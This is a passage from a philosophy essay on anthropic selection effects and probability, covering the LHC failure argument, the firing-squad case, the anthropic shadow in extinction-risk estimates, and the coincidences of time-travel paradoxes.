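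The collider has the same problem. The factor of 5 in the table requires all the branches to be real. If there is only one world, a lethal collider that works leaves no observers in it, so survivors can rule that possibility out. The remaining possibilities are a lethal collider that failed, a safe one that failed and a safe one that worked. Seeing a failure eliminates the safe collider that worked and doesn't change the odds between the other two. To get a factor of 5 in a single world, someone would have to transfer all the probability of the destroyed world to the lethal collider that failed.

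### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie's best-known example suggests that survivors can learn something from their own survival, which the argument that failures reveal nothing may seem to rule out. Fifty expert marksmen line up to execute a prisoner, and all of them miss. If they had not missed, the prisoner would not be alive to think about it. Leslie holds that the prisoner should still be astonished, and may suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

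Most philosophers who discuss the case agree. Suppose each marksman had one chance in ten of missing by accident. If their shots were independent, the probability that all fifty missed was 10⁻⁵⁰. If they had agreed to miss, survival was practically certain. Even if the prisoner had given such a plot only one chance in a million, the odds in its favour are now about 10⁴⁴ to 1. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but this doesn't make fifty accidental misses any more probable.

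Sober at first resisted this conclusion, in *The Design Argument*. He used the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of someone who fishes a lake with a net that cannot hold small fish and catches only large ones. The catch is not evidence that the lake contains only large fish, because the net would have caught only large fish anyway. Sober argued that one has to take into account how an observation was made. The prisoner can observe the result only by surviving, and given that the prisoner is alive to observe anything, survival has a probability of 1 with or without a plot. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the prisoner can't infer a plot. A bystander can, because the bystander would have lived through the execution either way.

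This is hard to accept, for the same reason as the disagreement between the Earth and Mars. The bystander could tell the prisoner all the evidence for a plot, but the prisoner would already know it. Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) treats the case differently, because the prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired and could have asked then how probable survival would be with a plot and without one. Nobody existed before the laws of physics were in place, so nobody could have asked beforehand how probable it was that they would permit life. Sober could therefore let the prisoner suspect a plot and still reject his main target, the argument that the universe's suitability for life is evidence of a designer.

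The people waiting for CERN to start its collider were in the prisoner's position. They were alive beforehand and could have worked out the probability that they would live to see a failure. That probability is f, the chance that the collider fails, whether the collider is lethal or safe. So the reasoning that lets the prisoner suspect a plot also implies that a failure is no evidence of a lethal collider. Each failure favors a lethal collider by a factor of 1/f only if we leave out the improbability of surviving, as Sober's first reply did.

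Like the prisoner, survivors of thirteen failures should look for an explanation that would make the failures probable, such as sabotage or a bad design. The theory that a working collider would kill everyone isn't such an explanation, because thirteen failures are just as improbable if it's true as if it's false.

Seeing a collider work is much more informative than seeing it fail. If a lethal collider would kill everyone at once, then surviving its operation completely refutes the hypothesis that it is lethal, and people survived years of the LHC running. Their survival is weaker evidence against a slower disaster, such as a small black hole that takes decades to consume the Earth. But the argument from selection is also weaker in that case, because people would have time to see the machine work.

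### A long run without a catastrophe

The same questions arise when people have seen no disasters at all. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars from how often such events happened in the past. But no one will ever find, in their planet's recent past, a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that scientists therefore systematically underestimate how often the worst catastrophes happen. They called this effect an anthropic shadow.

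A simple version of their argument has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability c and, if it happens, kills everyone with probability k. The fraction of inhabited planets that have it in their past is

c × (1 − k) / (1 − c × k)

If c is one half and k is 90%, half of all planets suffer the catastrophe, but only one in 11 of the planets that still have observers shows signs of it. As k approaches 1, this fraction falls to zero whatever the value of c. On this view, finding no signs of a past catastrophe is therefore no evidence about the risk of an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

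The fractions are correct, but they don't imply that observers should correct their estimates. Suppose that k is 90% and that people with no catastrophe in their past are choosing between two values of c, one half and one tenth. If they count only planets with survivors, the probability of a clean record is 90.9% for the higher value and 98.9% for the lower, so the record favours the lower value by a factor of only 1.09. But if they also count their survival as evidence, the probability of being alive with a clean record is 1 − c, which favours the lower value by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

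A historian who had never heard of selection effects would also have got 1.8. The two methods also agree if the record contains a catastrophe that people survived. The probability of such a catastrophe is c × (1 − k), and 1 − k cancels because it is the same for both values of c. The result favours the higher value by 5 to 1, as the simple estimate does. Catastrophes that leave no survivors are missing from survivors' records, but the existence of survivors is evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

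The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the anthropic shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could discover that a past catastrophe had wiped out all life on Earth. But he denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record in the way that studying only surviving companies biases estimates of how often companies fail. Someone who studies only surviving companies doesn't know how many others there were and learns nothing from finding a survivor in the sample, whereas people who ask about their own planet didn't select it from a list of survivors.

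A defender of the shadow could reply that the universe may contain so many planets that some would have survivors even if catastrophes were common, so the fact that somebody survived is no evidence that catastrophes are rare. But we know more specifically that we survived, and this reply discards that information. Self-sampling among survivors gives the factor of 1.09, and adding self-indication restores 1.8, as it restored the last prisoner's odds. *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too* (2023) argues that self-sampling does not support the shadow either, which is right if the reference class includes those who died.

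The difference matters for estimates of how long humanity is likely to last. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would have been about 10%. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. This calculation depends on a clean record being evidence of low risk. They tested several ways survival might have biased their data and found that the limits were unlikely to change much.

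One can partly avoid the dispute by looking for evidence that would be visible whether or not the danger had struck the Earth. Five months before the LHC accident, Sandberg listed several reassuring facts of this kind on his blog, writing as Anders3 (2008). One was the low rate of supernovae. If some natural process often made stars explode, astronomers could safely see it happen to distant stars. Another was that the Earth formed relatively late. If the universe often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster came. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had used this in 2005 to argue that such disasters strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. Their argument treats us as a random sample of observers, so it doesn't avoid the dispute entirely. Sandberg also mentioned a less comforting fact, that we see no sign of other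 civilizations, which might mean that something tends to destroy them.

The safety case for the LHC used a similar argument. The Earth has survived cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces, but as a comment on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* explains, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass harmlessly through the planet, whereas some of those made in a collider would be slow enough to stay. Mangano and another physicist, Steven Giddings, therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see very old stars of this kind, which they could not if such black holes had been destroying them.

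## The time traveller whose attempts to change the past always fail

If a working collider kills everyone, survivors see only failures because a success leaves nobody to see it. A time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather before his own father is conceived must also fail every time, but in his case success never happens at all, because it would contradict the events that led to the attempt.

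In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis tells the story of Tim, who hates his grandfather. Grandfather died in his bed in 1957. Tim builds a time machine, travels to 1920, buys a rifle, practises for hours and rents a room on Grandfather's route to work. One day in 1921, Grandfather walks past within twenty yards of him. Grandfather won't father a child until 1922, so if Tim kills him, Tim will never be born. There is only one 1921, and Grandfather survived it, so Tim must fail. He fails "for some commonplace reason", such as being distracted by a noise, missing, losing his nerve or feeling a moment of mercy. Lewis's account doesn't require a guardian of history to stop him.

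Tom, another sniper down the street, is waiting for Grandfather's business partner, who lived until 1934. Tom is just like Tim except that he is not a time traveller. When Tom fails, we say that he could have succeeded, and Lewis thinks we should say the same of Tim. What someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Lewis could speak Finnish, given his larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never learned it. Tim can kill Grandfather, given his rifle and his clear view, but not given that Grandfather lived until 1957.

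### Before and after the outcome is known

The probability of failure depends on which facts we hold fixed in the same way. Suppose that each attempt fails only one time in ten and that Tim makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. But if we know that Grandfather lived until 1957, we know that all ten failed:

P(ten failures) = 1/10¹⁰

P(ten failures | Grandfather lived) = 1

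Both figures are correct, and the difference between them doesn't depend on time travel. A historian who knows that the partner lived until 1934 and finds that Tom shot at him ten times in 1921 can be certain that Tom failed all ten times, but that doesn't mean the failures were likely in 1921.

Someone predicting the result of an attempt should use everything they know, including the victim's later life, but someone explaining the failures shouldn't hold the victim's survival fixed. Doing so makes the failures certain on every explanation, so every likelihood ratio is 1. Sober's first reply about the firing squad made this mistake. The historian should use the probability of the failures before the outcome was known. If there was one chance in 1,000 that Tom's rifle had bent sights and couldn't hit anything, ten failures make bent sights about 10 million times as probable as ten separate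 accidents.

### Horwich's argument from coincidences

Paul Horwich accepted Lewis's defence of the possibility of time travel, but argued in *Asymmetries in Time* (1987) that some kinds of trip are very unlikely. Sider (2002), in *Time Travel, Coincidences and Counterfactuals*, illustrates the argument with an Institute for Autoinfanticide, which sends legions of assassins back to kill themselves as infants. They all fail. Some slip on banana peels, some change their minds and others kill the wrong child. According to Horwich, frequent trips of this kind would produce long strings of coincidences. We have good reason to think such strings don't occur, and therefore that such trips don't either.

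Horwich ruled out the strings because of a principle about events that regularly go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) illustrates it with two students who wear the same outfit to class. This may be chance if it happens once, but if it happens every week of the semester, one student is probably copying the other, or both are copying someone else. Horwich held that when two kinds of event go together, either a chain of events connects them or an earlier event leads to both. We never find two kinds of event connected only by something that happens after both. Yet nobody drops a banana peel because an assassin is coming, and nothing earlier seems to bring the peel and the assassin together. Horwich called a long run of such failures "a very striking coincidence".

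Even if the argument works, it applies to fewer trips than one might expect. Sider points out that thousands of time travellers could be among us now if none of them wants to change anything. People in the distant future might also regard our era as ancient history and not bother with it. And the argument wouldn't apply to particles that travelled back in time, because they have no plans that could fail.

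### Improbable on which assumption?

Nicholas J. J. Smith replied to Horwich in *Bananas Enough for Time Travel?* (1997) that never having seen such strings of coincidences doesn't entitle us to dismiss a specific reason to expect them. Past sunrises may reassure an anxious friend that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they don't refute an astronomer who has found a reason why the Earth will stop rotating overnight.

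Let S be a string of ten failures by skilled assassins, and let T be the hypothesis that time travellers make such attempts on their own ancestors. For simplicity, suppose that without time travel there is one series of ten attempts. S then has a probability of 1 if T is true and 1 in 10 billion if T is false. Its overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how probable T is. If T has a prior of one in 1,000, the probability of S is also about one in 1,000. Only someone who already thinks T extremely improbable can put the probability of S near 1 in 10 billion, so that low probability can't be the reason for rejecting T.

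The philosopher Huw Price endorsed Horwich's argument in 1996, writing that time travel could be made to imply "propositions of arbitrarily low probability". In *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (2026), Price withdraws this and agrees that the argument begs the question.

If time travellers had often made such attempts where others were watching, somebody would probably have noticed the strange accidents, so their absence is evidence against frequent trips to those times and places. It's weaker evidence against trips that end in a change of heart, because a time traveller who loses his nerve looks like anyone else who does. As Sider argues, we can also infer little about the future from the absence of assassins so far, because it is a fact about our era, not a law of nature.

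Smith also replies that time travel doesn't by itself produce long strings of unexplained coincidences. He argues that any time travel story with such a string also includes an earlier, very improbable coincidence. A calculation supports him if we assume that consistency rules out the histories in which Tim succeeds but leaves the relative chances of all the others unchanged. (The bad-luck theory treats failures similarly, although a working collider would not contradict anything.) Suppose Tim's machine has a 1% chance of never starting and his rifle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useless. If he arrives, he makes ten attempts.

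| How Grandfather survives | Chance before excluding Tim's success | Share of the consistent histories |
|---|---|---|
| The time machine never starts | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Tim arrives with a useless rifle | about 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Tim arrives with a good rifle and has ten separate accidents | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 110 million |

Time travel would then rarely involve the coincidences that Horwich described. Usually Tim would never leave home, and if he did, a single fault would normally account for all ten failures. Horwich would still be right that skilled assassins seldom reach their own ancestors, but that would be no reason to doubt that other people travel in time. The result depends on the assumption about relative chances, which logic doesn't require.

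In *The Coincidences of Time Travel*, Dowe (2003) accepts one of Smith's objections and rejects the other. He concludes that time travel presents nothing inexplicable, unless the idea of explanation behind Horwich's argument is flawed.

But answering Horwich doesn't make time travel plausible. Price compares Lewis's defence with a possible defence of Aristotle, who thought that heavy things fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On Aristotle's view, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should fall faster than the heavy stone alone because together they weigh more. Aristotle's defender could reply that contradictions never happen, so some accident must always spoil the experiment. Calling those accidents improbable would beg the question, but we can still reject Aristotle's theory because Galileo's is simpler and needs no accidents.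 Price thinks it reasonable to reject time travel on similar grounds, since he knows of no strong argument that it happens.

### Failures that follow from the description

Sider explains the assassins' failures by comparing them with "permanent bachelors", whom he defines as people who never marry. Some of them try to marry, but every attempt fails, whether because of cold feet or a fatal slip on the way to the altar. No force keeps them single. Anyone who succeeded would not be a permanent bachelor, so the definition includes only those who don't try or whose attempts all fail. After lightning has killed his fifteenth bride, a permanent bachelor might reasonably suspect that something is causing these accidents. Sider says this suspicion would be mistaken, because some possible people do have luck that bad.

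But like the prisoner who survives the firing squad, the bachelor would be right to be suspicious. We know his accidents are coincidences only because Sider stipulates it. The definition of "permanent bachelor" explains why every permanent bachelor fails to marry, but not why this man's brides keep getting struck by lightning.

Ismael's *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (2003) discusses a machine, designed by the philosopher John Earman, that removes human motives from the problem. A rocket fires a probe into the past unless its safety switch is on. The switch comes on only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If everything worked, the rocket would fire if and only if it didn't fire, so something must always go wrong. Ismael imagines technicians trying to launch 70 such rockets once a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. All of the roughly 417 million attempts end in a malfunction.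 She thinks this is no more a coincidence than the fact that all her unsuccessful phone calls to her mother failed.

She then makes the case harder for herself by adding a button that overrides the safety switch at the last moment. When the button is down, the probe can arrive without preventing its own launch, and the rockets rarely malfunction. When it is up, they always malfunction, although the button has no effect on the parts that fail. The failures are therefore correlated with the button's position, which is not defined in terms of failure, and this looks like the kind of coincidence Horwich had in mind.

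Ismael answers that with the button up, the rocket could not have been launched unless something went wrong afterwards. The malfunction is therefore one of the conditions that made the launch possible, and anyone who sees the launch can infer the malfunction. The same reasoning applies to Tim. His slip lets Grandfather live, which leads to Tim's birth and eventually to his attempt. A chain of events connects the slip to the attempt, as Horwich's principle requires, but part of the chain runs backwards in time.

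Philosophers still disagree about whether this leaves anything to explain. In *On Lewis's Way Out*, Smith (2026) calls it a confusion to ask what stops a time traveller from changing the past, like asking what stopped someone from putting his shoes both in the cupboard and not in the cupboard. Loewenstein (2026), in *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic*, replies that logic rules out Grandfather both surviving and not surviving, but doesn't determine which happens. Normally causes determine that, so she thinks Tim's failure still seems to need a cause. Each particular failure has one, such as a jammed gun, but Loewenstein thinks we still lack a reason why some such cause must always turn up.

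### What a bystander should believe

Suppose a bystander in 1921 watches a gunman try to kill Grandfather ten times and fail each time. The bystander knows nothing about Grandfather's future, so he can't treat the failures as certain. If the gunman is an ordinary skilled assassin, the probability of ten failures is 1 in 10 billion. But the gunman may be incompetent, or he may be Grandfather's grandson from the future.

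The table assumes that an incompetent assassin fails nine times in ten. The priors are only for illustration, and the one for the grandson is generous.

| The gunman is | Prior | Likelihood of ten failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled assassin from 1921 | about 99% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 35 million |
| An incompetent assassin from 1921 | 1% | 35% | 99.97% |
| A skilled assassin and Grandfather's grandson | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in 3,500 |

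The bystander should conclude that the gunman is incompetent. The failures favour the grandson over a skilled assassin from 1921 by 10 billion to 1, but over an incompetent one by less than 3 to 1. They make time travel nearly 300 times as probable as before, but it remains very unlikely. On these figures, it would take 88 failures in a row to make the grandson more probable than the incompetent assassin. Even then, blanks would be a more probable explanation than the grandson if the chance beforehand that somebody had loaded the gun with them was more than one in a million, since blanks also make every failure certain.

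The likelihood of 1 for the grandson is also less impressive than it looks, because calling the gunman Grandfather's grandson already implies that Grandfather will survive. The prior has to reflect how improbable his survival is when a skilled assassin makes ten attempts. Suppose the bystander assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to the hypothesis that someone like Tim will build a time machine and try to use it. If the earlier assumption about consistent histories is right, only about one such history in 110 million contains a skilled Tim who fails ten times by accident. The prior for the grandson is then about 1 in 11 billion, and the ten failures raise it only to about 1 in 39 million.

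The bystander could learn more by watching the gunman shoot at other targets. If he hits 90 out of 100, he isn't a bad shot, but he may pity this victim or have an accomplice who keeps tampering with his gun. Watching other people shoot at Grandfather wouldn't identify the time traveller, because Grandfather lived until 1957 and so Tom would have failed to kill him too.

Asking the gunman to predict next week's horse races would be more useful. The chance of naming the winners of ten races by luck, with ten evenly matched horses in each, is again 1 in 10 billion. If he succeeded, being a bad shot could not explain it, though cheating could.
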